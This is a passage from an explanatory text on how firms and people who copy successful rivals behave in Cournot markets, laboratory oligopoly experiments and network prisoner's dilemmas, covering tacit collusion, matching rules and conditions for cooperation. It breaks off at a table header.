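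Alós-Ferrer's proof assumes that marginal costs rise and that each extra unit lowers the price by at least as much as the previous one. The market with spending of 120 meets neither condition, but the comparisons in the table still come out the same way. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2017), in *Cournot vs. Walras*, add that the theorem does not show how often firms choose each quantity in the range. The range also narrows as the number of firms grows. With ten firms and spending of 120, total output is 10.8 at the Nash outcome and 12 at the competitive one.

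### The best profit or the average profit

Alós-Ferrer's theorem holds for any number of remembered rounds, but the outcome changes if firms rate a quantity by its average remembered profit instead of its highest. Bergin and Bernhardt (2006) proved in *Cooperation through Imitation* that if such firms remember enough rounds, the cartel outcome is the only stochastically stable one.

Two examples from the market with spending of 120 show why. In the first, both firms have produced 6 for ten rounds and each earned 10 per round. Firm A then cuts to 3 and earns 20, while B stays at 6 and earns 30. The highest remembered profit from producing 6 is now 30, so firms that choose the output with the highest remembered profit produce 6. The average profit from producing 6 is only 11.8, so firms that choose the output with the highest average profit produce 3 and earn 40 each.

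In the second, both firms have produced the cartel quantity of 0.1 for a long time and earned 69 per round. Firm A tries 1 and earns 109, so B copies it, and from then on both earn 60. The average profit from producing 1 falls as the poor rounds accumulate:

| Rounds since A first tried 1 (including that round) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit from producing 1 | 109 | 84.5 | 76.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 68.2 |

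If the firms remember 100 rounds, their average profit from producing 0.1 is about 68.5, so they go back to producing 0.1 after six rounds. Firms that go by the best profit would keep producing 1 because it once earned 109. By the time they forgot that round, they would also have forgotten what the cartel quantity earned.

Firms therefore leave the cartel outcome for good only if they make enough mistakes, close enough together, to push the cartel profits out of memory or lower their average. The longer the firms' memory, the more mistakes this takes. Reaching the cartel outcome never takes more mistakes than there are firms, because if all of them try the cartel quantity at once, they earn more than at any other shared quantity. In an example with two firms and three possible quantities, Bergin and Bernhardt found that remembering 14 rounds is enough to make the cartel outcome the only stable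 one.

Even a short memory can move firms away from the competitive outcome. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, each unit costs 10 and both firms produce the competitive quantity of 45, which earns them nothing. If one firm cuts to 44, it earns 44 and its rival earns 45. Over the two rounds, producing 45 has earned an average of only 22.5, compared with 44 for producing 44, so both firms produce 44 in the next round.

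However, the firms could take a very long time to reach the cartel outcome. A firm that cuts its output below the Nash quantity alone earns less than before, so both firms have to cut at the same time. Suppose they can choose any whole quantity from 1 to 6 and each makes a mistake 1% of the time. From the Nash quantity of 3, both firms would cut in the same round only about once in 90,000 rounds. At the same rate of mistakes, firms without memory needed about 300 rounds to reach the competitive outcome. Bergin and Bernhardt allow firms' experiments to be correlated, for example because all firms react to the same public event. This could make joint cuts much more common.

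They also considered firms that only avoid whichever remembered quantity has the worst average profit. With a long memory, these firms end up producing a quantity between the cartel and Nash quantities. Bergin and Bernhardt present their result as an explanation of how firms could behave like a cartel without intending to. The "cooperation" in their title is among the firms and harms buyers.

### Imitators and best responders in the same market

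Firms may also differ in how they choose. Schipper (2005), in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, studied markets in which some firms always copy the most successful firm and the others always play a best response to their rivals' last output. He set out to prove Milton Friedman's claim that competition favours firms that maximise profit, but found the opposite.

Suppose one firm of each type competes in the market where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10. Each firm produces the Nash quantity of 30 and earns 900. The imitator then produces 40 by mistake.

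| | Imitator produces | Best responder produces | Imitator earns | Best responder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| The imitator tries 40 | 40 | 30 | 800 | 600 |
| The best responder adjusts | 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 625 |

After its mistake, the imitator earns more than the best responder, so it keeps producing 40. The best responder then cuts its output because producing less now earns it more, and this makes the imitator's mistake profitable. If the imitator instead cuts its output to 20, it earns 800 while the best responder earns 1,200, so it copies the best responder and returns to 30.

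A market with an imitator and a best responder can settle only where the imitator earns at least as much as the best responder, since otherwise the imitator would copy the best responder. The two earn the same only at the Nash outcome, and one mistake is enough to move the market away from it. Schipper proved that in markets with rising marginal costs, imitators earn strictly more than best responders in the long run.

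The best responder could match the imitator's output, but it would earn less. Against an imitator that produces 45, for example, it earns about 506 with its best response and nothing if it also produces 45. Schipper compares imitation to a commitment that the best responder does not want to make. He also argues that predicting the imitator's behaviour would not help much, because the imitator would copy any quantity that put the other firm ahead.

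Schipper also considered firms that could change their method. If they rarely did so, each method would have time to earn its long-run profit, and since imitators earn more, he expected them to take over the market. He added that this advantage would probably disappear if imitators had longer memories, because they might notice that their own profits had fallen and return to what they did before.

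### Copying another firm's method

Ding and colleagues tested this conjecture by letting firms copy methods as well as quantities. Occasionally, a firm reconsiders whether to imitate or to play best responses. It can only adopt a method that some firm in the market already uses, and it always has some chance of adopting the method of the firm with the highest average profit. Each firm calculates this average over the rounds since it last reconsidered its method, up to a maximum number of rounds. Firms sometimes make mistakes in choosing a quantity, and they make mistakes in choosing a method no more often.

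Without mistakes, all firms end up using the same method. If they all play best responses, they settle at the Nash quantity. If they all imitate, they can settle at any shared quantity. In Vega-Redondo's model, firms leave the competitive quantity only after at least two simultaneous mistakes. When firms can also copy methods, one mistake in choosing a method is enough.

Suppose both firms in the market where the price is 100 minus total output are imitators. Each has produced 45 and made no profit for ten rounds. Firm A then switches to best responses by mistake and cuts its output to 22.5.

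| | A (best responder) | B (imitator) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the latest round | 506 | 1,012.5 |
| Rounds since the firm last reconsidered its method | 1 | 11 |
| Average profit over those rounds | 506 | 92 |

B earns twice as much as A, as Schipper's result implies. But B's average includes ten rounds without profit, whereas A's covers only the rounds since the switch. If B now reconsiders, best responses look far better than imitation, and B adopts them. Both firms then adjust until each produces 30 and earns 900.

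B has to reconsider quickly, because if it keeps earning 1,012.5, the two averages are equal after ten rounds and imitation looks better from then on. Schipper had assumed that firms rarely change their methods, so long-run profits determine which method they choose. In Ding and colleagues' model, quick reconsideration may be unlikely, but its probability stays the same as mistakes become rarer, so the calculation of stochastic stability counts only A's mistake.

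One mistake can also be enough even if firms don't compare profits from different times. Suppose A adopts best responses but hasn't yet changed its quantity. Both firms still produce 45 and earn nothing, so the two methods have earned the same profit. B may then switch too, since a firm that reconsiders can pick either of two equally good methods. Once both firms play best responses, they move to the Nash quantity.

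The same kind of tie can bring imitation back. If one of two best responders at the Nash quantity becomes an imitator by mistake, it keeps producing 30 and earns the same as before. The other may then adopt imitation too. If either firm later tries 45 by mistake, both can return to the competitive outcome.

The stochastically stable outcomes depend on whether firms make more mistakes in choosing a method or in choosing a quantity. If mistakes in choosing a method are rarer, two outcomes are stable, one with best responders producing the Nash quantity and the other with imitators producing the competitive quantity. A single mistake in choosing a quantity can move firms away from any other resting point, but not from these two.

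If both kinds of mistake are equally common, one mistake is enough to leave any resting point, and many more outcomes become stable. In an example from Ding and colleagues, four firms face a price of 90 minus total output, and making q units costs a firm q²/2. The cartel quantity is 10 per firm, the Nash quantity 15 and the competitive quantity 18. Suppose that after some changes of method all four firms are imitators that produce 15.

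1. One firm tries 24 by mistake. The price is 21, so this firm earns 216 and the others about 203. They copy it.
2. With all four producing 24, the price falls to zero and each firm loses 288.
3. One firm cuts its output to 10 by mistake. The price rises to 8, so this firm earns 30 while the others lose 96 each. They copy the cut, and all four now produce the cartel quantity and earn 450.

Every whole quantity from 0 to 60 is stable in this example, so the prediction excludes very little. With only two firms, the range starts at the Nash quantity, so the cartel quantity is not stable. In the market where the price is 100 minus total output, the two-firm range is 30 to 60 per firm.

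Best responders can therefore survive, but these results do not show that they usually will. Ding and colleagues' model also omits the cost of using each method, although the two require different information. Modelling the choice of method in other ways leads to different results. In *An Evolutionary Model with Best Response and Imitative Rules*, Cerboni Baiardi and Naimzada assume that the more successful method attracts more followers and that imitators copy in proportion to performance. Their model has a resting point where both methods coexist and all firms produce the Nash quantity.

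## Do people in market experiments copy their rivals, and do they end up competing or colluding?

In the models, firms can end up anywhere from the cartel outcome to the competitive one, depending on the rule they follow. To find out which rules people use, economists pay volunteers to run firms in laboratory markets. In experiments with a few dozen rounds, people who can see their rivals' profits compete hard, partly because some of them copy the most profitable firm. Over hundreds of rounds, many pairs of players learn to collude instead.

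### Seeing rivals' profits

A player can copy the most profitable firm only if she can see what each firm produced and earned. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, varied this information among 120 students in Berlin, who played in fixed groups of four for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Total output would be 49.5 if the firms colluded, 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 under perfect competition.

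| What players knew about demand and costs | Did they see each rival's output and profit? | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | No | 82.6 |
| Everything | Yes | 91.6 |
| Nothing | No | 93.6 |
| Only that all firms were alike, that conditions stayed the same and that more output meant a lower price | Yes | 96.4 |
| Nothing | Yes | 138.9 |

Seeing rivals' results raised output both for players who knew the market and for players who knew nothing about it. But the last row is not good evidence of copying. The price is below cost when total output exceeds 99, and copying the firm that lost the least would have brought output back down. The players in that row lost money in almost every round, and Huck and colleagues suspect that they did not understand their situation.

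Players who knew the market had a calculator that could find their best response, and they mostly moved towards it. Among those who could also see their rivals' results, only 6 of 24 clearly tended to move towards the most profitable firm's output. Copying the most profitable firm played a much larger part among players who had only the three basic facts about the market. No group colluded, and average output was above the Nash level in every group.

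Competition authorities usually worry that firms will collude more easily if they can watch one another. The European Commission, for example, often lets trade associations publish only industry totals. Huck and colleagues, however, concluded from their results that it would be better to tell all firms what their rivals produce and earn.

Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, also varied what players could see, this time in three-firm markets. They expected one kind of information to encourage players to copy the most successful firm, which leads to the competitive outcome, and another to encourage them to forecast their rivals' output and respond to it, which leads to the Nash outcome. They expected the third to encourage players to follow the "exemplary" firm, whose output would earn everyone the most if all adopted it, which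 leads to the cartel outcome. The results largely fitted these expectations.

Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, combined 50 versions of market experiments from 18 studies, all with more than two firms. They used a scale on which 0 is the Nash outcome, 1 is the cartel outcome and negative numbers mean more competition than Nash. Markets in which players saw each other's profits averaged −0.53, while the others averaged about 0. The difference remained when they left out the studies designed to test the effect of information, so journals' preference for striking results probably does not explain it. Showing players each rival's output seemed to help collusion once they controlled for the effect of showing profits, but this finding was less reliable.

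Knowing that they would see profits made no significant difference to players in the first round, before they had seen any. This fits the idea that they react to what successful rivals do. Fiala and Suetens note that seeing profits may also make players think more about money or resent unequal earnings, and their data cannot separate these explanations.

### Harder decisions

Copying takes little thought, so people might do more of it when a decision is difficult. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003), in *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, tested this with students in Barcelona, who played for 22 rounds in markets of two or three firms. In the easy version, players had unlimited time and a table of the profits from every combination of outputs. In the hard version, they had one minute per round and had to work out profits from awkwardly arranged lists of prices and costs.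 In the hardest version, they did not get the list of prices. Both harder versions showed every firm's profit and marked the most profitable output with a border of asterisks.

The table shows average output per player in the last two rounds, which paid ten times as much as the others.

| | Cartel | Nash | Competitive | Easy | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 15 | 20 | 30 | 18.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
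| Three firms | 15 | 22 | 30 | 23.7 | 24.3 | 26.4 |

Output tended to be higher in the harder versions, where players' choices were more scattered and players moved towards their best response less often. More copying doesn't explain the higher output, because imitate-the-best predicted choices less well in the harder two-firm markets and about equally well in all the three-firm markets.

Bosch-Domènech and Vriend also ran an easy two-firm version in which only the player with the higher profit in each round earned money. Everyone chose 30, the competitive quantity, in the last two rounds. Players can therefore find this quantity when only the higher earner is paid, and the lower output in the other easy markets suggests that few people there were trying to beat their rivals.

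Part of the fierce competition in Berlin may have come from the range of quantities players could choose. The limit in Barcelona was 32, just above the competitive quantity, while in Berlin it was 100, about four times the competitive quantity. People who know nothing about a market tend to start near the middle of the range, which in Berlin meant heavy losses for everyone. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend also simulated players who copied the best and sometimes experimented, and average output was always greater with the higher limit.

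### Twelve hundred rounds

Friedman and colleagues studied what happens when people have much more time to learn. Their 72 students in Santa Cruz, California, played either in the two-firm market where buyers spend 120 or in a three-firm version of it. They played three blocks of 400 four-second rounds, with new partners in each block. Each player set her quantity with a slider, which stayed where it was unless she moved it, and then saw each firm's quantity and profit plotted as a dot. Players knew only that their earnings depended on the choices of everyone in their market, under a fixed rule that was the same for all of them.

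| | Two firms: quantity | Two firms: profit | Three firms: quantity | Three firms: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Competitive outcome* | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| *Nash outcome* | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
| *Cartel outcome* | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |
| Median, rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| Median, rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| Median, rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 | 21.2 |
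| Median, rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |

The first 50 rounds looked like the earlier experiments. Players in two-firm markets produced far more than the average of about 3 that random choices would give, and earned much less than they would have at the Nash outcome. Output then began to fall. In the two-firm markets it reached the Nash quantity after roughly 100 rounds and kept falling, almost to the cartel quantity.

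The firms gained at the buyers' expense. At the median price in the two-firm markets, spending 120 bought 8.6 units in the first 50 rounds and 1.1 units in the last 400. In the three-firm markets, the number of units fell from 9.6 to 6.4 over the same period.

Some pairs did not collude, so average output in the last block of the two-firm markets was 1.34, compared with a median of 0.28. Average profit was 56.6. The three-firm markets varied even more, and one of them colluded perfectly in the last block. Players switched partners only within sets of six people, so each type of market provides just six independent observations. Still, median output fell from the first block to the last in all twelve sets.

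To move from the Nash outcome to the cartel outcome, either one firm has to accept a lower profit for a while or the firms have to cut output together. In the model of firms that remember average profits, joint cuts happen only by mistake and can take tens of thousands of rounds. People were much quicker. In some markets the players cut output at about the same time, and in others one player cut first, which showed the others that higher profits were possible.

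### From copying the best to matching

To see which rules players were using, Friedman and colleagues estimated how each player's change in quantity depended on three things:

- the gap between her quantity and the average of the others;
- the gap between her quantity and the highest quantity in the market;
- whether her last change had raised or lowered her profit.

Because the largest firm earns the most in this market, moving towards the highest quantity is the same as copying the best.

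In the first 50 rounds, players in two-firm markets closed about 59% of the gap between their own quantity and the highest quantity, and almost ignored the average. In the last 50 rounds, they closed about 32% of the gap to the other firm's quantity, whether it was higher or lower, and any additional effect of the highest quantity was too small to distinguish from zero. Players in three-firm markets made the same change, closing 66% of the gap to the highest quantity in the first 50 rounds and 56% of the gap to the average in the last 50.

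Suppose again that firm A produced 2 and firm B produced 4. Leaving aside the effect of their own last changes and any general trend, the estimates imply these moves:

| | Firm A (made 2) | Firm B (made 4) |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 rounds | up by 1.2 | no change |
| Last 50 rounds | up by 0.8 | down by 0.6 |

Firm B's column shows the important difference. Under imitate-the-best, the more profitable firm doesn't change its output, so total output can only rise. Under matching, both firms change their output, and a cut by one can lead the other to cut too.

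Friedman and colleagues then simulated players who followed the estimated rules but sometimes chose at random. Median output in the simulated two-firm markets was 4.3 with the early rules and 0.37 with the late ones, close to the real players' 4.54 and 0.28. This is only a modest test, because they also set how often the simulated players chose at random, and they needed rates of 10% in the early rounds and 2% in the late ones to match the data.

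### Win-continue, lose-reverse

Matching makes firms' quantities more alike but does not lower their total output. A rule that Friedman and colleagues call "win-continue, lose-reverse" pushes output down. A player who follows it keeps changing her quantity in the same direction if her last change raised her profit, and reverses direction otherwise. She needs to remember only her own last quantity and profit, and can ignore her rivals.

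Suppose two firms each produce 3 and earn 40. If both raise output to 3.5, each earns 35, so both reverse direction. Going back to 3 raises profit to 40, so both keep cutting output. Each earns 45 at 2.5 and 50 at 2, and this continues down to the cartel quantity, where each earns 69.

This works only if the firms move at the same time. If one firm changes its quantity while the other stays at 3, it earns about 39.6 at 3.5 and 39.5 at 2.5, both less than at 3, so it always returns to 3. Firms that take turns therefore end up at the Nash outcome, because each learns only what its own change does. They have to move together to learn that, in this market, any joint cut from equal quantities raises both firms' profits.

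The rule also tends to bring the firms' outputs closer together. Suppose A produces 1, B produces 0.3, and both raise output by 0.1. A's profit falls from 92 to 87 and B's rises from 35 to 38, so A reverses direction while B continues, and the gap narrows. If the firms instead move in opposite directions by the same amount, the price does not change, so the firm that cut output loses profit and reverses direction.

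Huck, Normann and Oechssler had already simulated a similar rule in their four-firm market. The simulated firms produced about 14.4 each, much closer to the cartel quantity of 12.4 than to the Nash quantity of 19.8. But the students in that experiment who saw only their own profits, the only information the rule requires, produced an average of about 23 each. Forty rounds may be too few, or players who cannot see each other may rarely change their output in the same direction at the same time. Matching solves the second problem because it keeps the firms' outputs close together, so they gain or lose from the same changes.

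### Punishing and forgiving

Matching a rival's output works like tit-for-tat. If one firm leaves the cartel outcome by raising its output, the other follows, and both soon earn less than before. If the first firm cuts back, the other does too. A player can punish and forgive this way knowing only the other firm's output. A player who copied whichever firm earned more would follow the increase but not the cut.

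The data show this pattern. After someone broke away from collusion, the market almost always passed through a stretch in which every firm earned less than at the Nash outcome, and only then returned to collusion. Players also got better at it, as the average lengths of these periods show:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms: rounds of unbroken collusion | 24 | 139 | 174 |
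| Two firms: rounds outside collusion after a break | 68 | 57 | 14 |
| Three firms: rounds of unbroken collusion | 3 | 38 | 67 |
| Three firms: rounds outside collusion after a break | 86 | 142 | 90 |

In the last block, a player in a two-firm market could gain about 40 in one round by cheating, but the pair then spent an average of 14 rounds outside collusion. With three firms, matching is a less precise punishment, because a player who raises output to punish one rival also hurts the other, and all three then have to lower output together.

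Most players did not know how to calculate a best response. At the end of some sessions, Friedman and colleagues paid them to say which of two quantities would earn more in a single round. All 12 people asked about the two-firm market knew that it pays to produce more than a rival who restricts output. None of them knew that against a rival who produces 3, producing 3 earns more than producing 6. They cannot have sustained collusion by threatening to return to the Nash outcome, as textbook theories often assume, because they did not know what that outcome was.

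Participants looked ahead to some extent. Groups that colluded tended to stop near the end of a block, when little time was left for punishment. People who matched purely out of habit would have had no reason to start cheating then.

### Markets with four firms

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion – A Comment*, repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with six two-firm and six four-firm markets. They kept the 1,200 four-second rounds and a similar display, but players stayed with the same rivals throughout. They used the demand and costs of the Berlin experiment because the cartel and competitive quantities in the Santa Cruz market lie at the ends of the slider, where players might drift for reasons other than colluding or competing.

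Two-firm markets again became fairly collusive. Average output per firm fell from 37.2 in the first 50 rounds to 29.3 in the last 400, between the Nash quantity of 33 and the cartel quantity of 24.75. Three of the six pairs kept to the cartel outcome, and the other three settled near the Nash outcome. In Santa Cruz, by contrast, no group had spent any significant time near the Nash outcome.

Output also fell in the four-firm markets, but the decline stopped after about 600 rounds. Average output stayed above the Nash quantity. Three of the markets hovered near the competitive outcome. One came close to the cartel outcome around round 800 and then returned to the Nash outcome.

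Four firms may collude less than two because coordination is harder or because each has more to gain from cheating. One measure of the incentive to collude is a firm's gain from the cartel, relative to the Nash outcome, divided by its gain from cheating on the cartel once. In the Heidelberg markets, this ratio is 0.89 with two firms and 0.64 with four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) varied the number of firms while keeping such incentives the same, and found that the number had no effect on collusion.

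Incentives do not explain the differences between the two long experiments, though. The same ratio is lower in Santa Cruz than in the corresponding Heidelberg markets, at 0.72 for two firms and 0.49 for three, yet the Santa Cruz pairs came closer to the cartel outcome. The three-firm markets in Santa Cruz also produced less than the Nash quantity, whereas on average the four-firm markets in Heidelberg did not. Some of this may be chance, because each experiment had so few markets.

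### Showing players what they could have earned

More information about one's own options can also hinder collusion. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, had 36 pairs of people in Berlin play 600 rounds of eight seconds each. The game had the same cartel, Nash and competitive quantities as the two-firm market in Santa Cruz. Everyone saw both players' choices and earnings. Half of the pairs also saw a curve showing what every other choice would have earned them in the previous round.

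| Rounds | Average quantity without the curve | Average quantity with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.65 | 3.37 |
| 26–300 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| 301–600 | 1.23 | 2.62 |

Players without the curve first copied rivals who produced more, then learned to follow rivals' cuts as well as their increases. Players with the curve moved towards its highest point, which is their best response, and soon reached the Nash outcome. There, the curve peaks at the quantity the player has already chosen, so it gives no reason to change. Over the last 300 rounds, players with the curve earned a median of €6.01, almost exactly what the Nash outcome pays, while those without it earned a median of €9.56.

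Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea suggest that people more readily give up a rule that serves them badly. Copying the most successful player drives profits so low that players look for another rule, while best responses earn a decent profit and give players no obvious reason to stop. Knowledge of the market kept output down in the 40-round Berlin experiment because players competed less fiercely, but over hundreds of rounds similar knowledge prevented collusion and so kept output up.

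### What the players' choices cannot show

Researchers see only players' choices and have to infer the rule behind them. In the easy two-firm markets tested in Barcelona, imitating the best, copying the average and repeating one's last choice all predicted players' decisions about equally well. In many pairs, both players had settled on the same quantity, and all three rules then predict that neither will change it.

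Even when quantities differ, the statistical method can confuse one rule with another. Friedman and colleagues tested their method on simulated players whose rules they knew. It could tell copying the best from matching, but it also found signs of best responses in players who never used them, so the researchers left best responses out of their estimates. Without them, simulated pairs who did play best responses looked like strong matchers. The conclusion that people in Santa Cruz matched therefore depends on other evidence that they did not play best responses. That evidence is the quiz and their median reply to each rival quantity, which was close to that quantity and far from the best response.

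It is also unclear how much the results depend on the very short rounds. A firm that set its output once a month would need 100 years to make 1,200 decisions, and more than eight years to reach the point at which players in Santa Cruz began to produce less than the Nash quantity. The number of rounds seems to matter more than the time that passes. The first 50 rounds took about three minutes in Santa Cruz and over an hour in earlier experiments, but players competed about equally hard in both. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea also got similar results with rounds of two, four and eight seconds. But nobody in these experiments had days to think, and trying a different quantity cost little. A player in Santa Cruz who cut her quantity from 3 to 0.1 for one round, while the other firm stayed at 3, gave up less than one US cent. A real firm that tried this might lose months of profit before it learned whether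 its rival would follow.

The long experiments also leave open whether publishing each firm's profits makes markets more competitive, as Huck, Normann and Oechssler proposed. The market experiments that Fiala and Suetens combined averaged 43 rounds and had at most 120, so many of them ended about when output in Santa Cruz began to fall. In Santa Cruz, Heidelberg and the 600-round experiment in Berlin, all players saw their rivals' quantities and profits, so there was no comparison group without this information. Players need to see profits to copy the best, but they can match their rivals' output if they see only quantities. If players do move from copying to matching, publishing both figures could increase competition at first and later help firms to collude.

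## When does copying the successful spread cooperation, and when does it spread free riding?

When firms in a market cooperate, buyers pay higher prices, but in many other social dilemmas cooperation harms no outsiders. If villagers share the work of keeping a well clean, each gains from the others' work and nobody outside the village is worse off. However, a free rider, who uses the well without helping to clean it, does better than her neighbours, and people who copy whoever does best may copy her. Whether free riding spreads this way depends largely on who interacts with whom and who copies whom.

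### The replicator equation

Suppose people in a very large population play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and everyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. Let x be the share who cooperate. A cooperator earns 3 if she meets another cooperator and 0 otherwise, so she averages 3x. A defector earns 5 if she meets a cooperator and 1 otherwise, so she averages 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors therefore average 1 + x more than cooperators, however many people cooperate.

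Now suppose that people use proportional imitation, and that each compares her average payoff with that of one random person. At any moment, a share x(1 − x) of the population consists of cooperators who are looking at a defector, and they switch at a rate proportional to the payoff gap. Defectors who look at cooperators see a lower payoff and stay as they are. The share of cooperators therefore changes at the rate

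x × (1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff).

The population's average payoff is x times the cooperators' payoff plus (1 − x) times the defectors' payoff. Substituting this gives a simpler form of the same expression:

x × (cooperators' payoff − average payoff).

This is the replicator equation. It also holds for any number of strategies, with each strategy's share growing at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the average payoff. Biologists first used the equation for natural selection, where successful types leave more offspring. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) lists proportional imitation as one of three copying rules that lead to it. The equation still holds if people don't know their average payoffs and compare the results of single meetings, because good and bad luck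 cancel out, as in Schlag's theorem.

Suppose that 90% of people cooperate at first, and that each person makes one comparison per round and copies with a probability equal to one fifth of the payoff difference.

| Round | Share who cooperate | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 5 | 64% | 1.91 | 3.54 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 28% | 0.84 | 2.12 | 1.76 |
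| 20 | 3% | 0.10 | 1.13 | 1.09 |

Anyone who switches to defection gains, but the people she meets lose more than she gains. Schlag's rule guaranteed a rising average payoff only because, in his setting, one person's choice did not affect what others earned. In this game the average falls towards 1, and the defectors whom everybody copied lose three quarters of their payoff.

### What copying cannot find, and what it can preserve

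The equation gives a rate of change of zero when x is 0 or 1. A population made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors stays that way, because nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses. Game theorists therefore distinguish imitative dynamics from "innovative" ones, in which people can also take up unused strategies.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a strictly dominated strategy, because defection gives a higher payoff whatever everyone else does. The replicator equation always eliminates such strategies if the better one is present, and so do many similar models of imitation. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that this elimination depends on how people find someone to copy. In the standard models, each person considers one other person at random, so she considers each strategy in proportion to how common it is. Other reasonable ways of finding someone to copy give rare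 strategies an advantage.

Suppose that one strategy always pays 100 and another always pays 80. Someone reviewing her strategy looks for a person who uses the other one, and tries once more if the first person she meets uses the same strategy as she does. If she finds someone different, she adopts that person's strategy with a probability proportional to what it pays. A third of the population goes on using the worse strategy. The second try matters most to users of the common strategy, who often meet people like themselves. It raises their chance of finding someone different from 33% to 56%, while the chance for users of the rare strategy rises from 67% to 89%. The extra attention to the rare strategy makes up for its lower payoff. With two tries, a worse strategy survives if it pays more than half as much as the better one.

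Following the majority can also protect a worse strategy, but only if that strategy is already common. If people consider copying what most of the others they meet are doing, a slightly worse strategy that starts with a clear majority can take over completely.

In these examples people do not compare the new payoff with their own, so some switch to a strategy with a lower payoff. If they only adopt a strategy with a higher average payoff, the dominated strategy dies out in any two-strategy game, and free riding again takes over the prisoner's dilemma. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that dominated strategies can survive even this kind of copying in some games with more strategies where the shares of people using each strategy keep cycling.

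### Copying neighbours on a grid

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May put the prisoner's dilemma on a large square grid. Each player used the same action against all eight of her neighbours, then copied whoever had earned the most among those neighbours and herself. Cooperation could survive even when the payoffs strongly favoured defection.

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) reran the simulation with a payoff of 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for anyone who meets a defector. Suppose cooperators fill one side of the grid and defectors the other, with a straight boundary between them.

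| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator far from the boundary | 8 | 56 |
| Cooperator at the boundary | 5 | 35 |
| Defector at the boundary | 3 | 30 |
| Defector far from the boundary | 0 | 0 |

A defector at the boundary sees a cooperator who earned 35 and copies her. A cooperator at the boundary has a neighbour who earned 56 by cooperating, so she keeps cooperating. The boundary therefore moves one row into the defectors' side every round.

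A lone defector among cooperators outearns her neighbours at first, with 80, and all eight copy her. But the nine defectors now mostly meet each other, and the highest earner among them gets 50. Every cooperator next to them can see another cooperator who earned 56, so the block stops growing. A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing and switches to defecting, but a square of four cooperators is enough to start a group that keeps spreading. This fits the simulations by Grujić and colleagues, in which cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting pattern.

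The rule here is imitate-the-best, which harms firms in a Cournot market, where they all face the same price. On the grid, neighbours can meet very different mixes of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators inside a group earn a lot because they meet each other, and the players who copy them join the group. This depends on the payoffs, though. If a defector earned 12 instead of 10 from each cooperator it met, a defector at the boundary would earn 36, and the boundary would not move.

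Ilan Eshel, Larry Samuelson and Avner Shaked (1998) studied players arranged in a circle, each with two neighbours. An altruist gives up some of her own payoff to give each neighbour a benefit of 1, while an egoist does neither. Each player adopts whichever action earned more on average among herself and her two neighbours. Suppose an altruist gives up 0.4. Where a row of altruists meets a row of egoists, the last altruist earns 0.6, the first egoist earns 1 and the egoist behind her earns 0. The first egoist sees that altruism earned 0.6 and egoism averaged 0.5, so she becomes an altruist. Altruists keep advancing until only small gaps of about two egoists remain. Since a group of altruists needs at least three members to last, altruists make up at least 60% of the circle on average if any survive.

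Altruism survives rare mistakes in a large circle. Three neighbours who become altruists by mistake can start a new group, while the number of mistakes needed to wipe out every group grows with the circle. But altruists cannot spread if the cost is above 0.5, or if players copy the single highest earner instead of the behaviour with the better average. In the second case, the egoist next to a group of altruists sees nobody nearby who earned more than she did.

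### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation*, found a condition that holds approximately for many kinds of network. Each player has k neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost c for each of them and gives each a benefit b, and a defector does neither. At each step, one random player gives up her strategy and takes over that of a neighbour. A neighbour's chance of being the model is proportional to a fixed baseline plus a small fraction of her payoff. (Biologists read this as a death followed by a birth, and call it death-birth updating.)

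If payoffs played no role, a single cooperator in a population of N would have a chance of 1/N of eventually taking over. Ohtsuki and colleagues say that selection favours cooperation if her chance is higher than that. They found that this requires

b/c > k.

Suppose a player about to copy someone is linked to both a cooperator and a defector. Cooperators tend to be linked to other cooperators, so the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. She gains b from that extra neighbour but loses c by helping each of her k neighbours, so she does better than the defector if b is greater than ck. With fewer neighbours, she loses less in total, and the benefits of cooperation stay within the group.

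Small changes in the copying rule change the condition. In what Ohtsuki and colleagues call imitation updating, the player may also keep her own strategy, with a chance that depends on her own payoff in the same way. Cooperation then needs a benefit-to-cost ratio above k + 2. On a ring, where k is 2, the thresholds are 2 and 4, so a ratio of 3 lies between them. Suppose that b is 3 and c is 1, and that a row of cooperators meets a row of defectors:

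| Player on the ring | Benefits received | Costs paid | Payoff |
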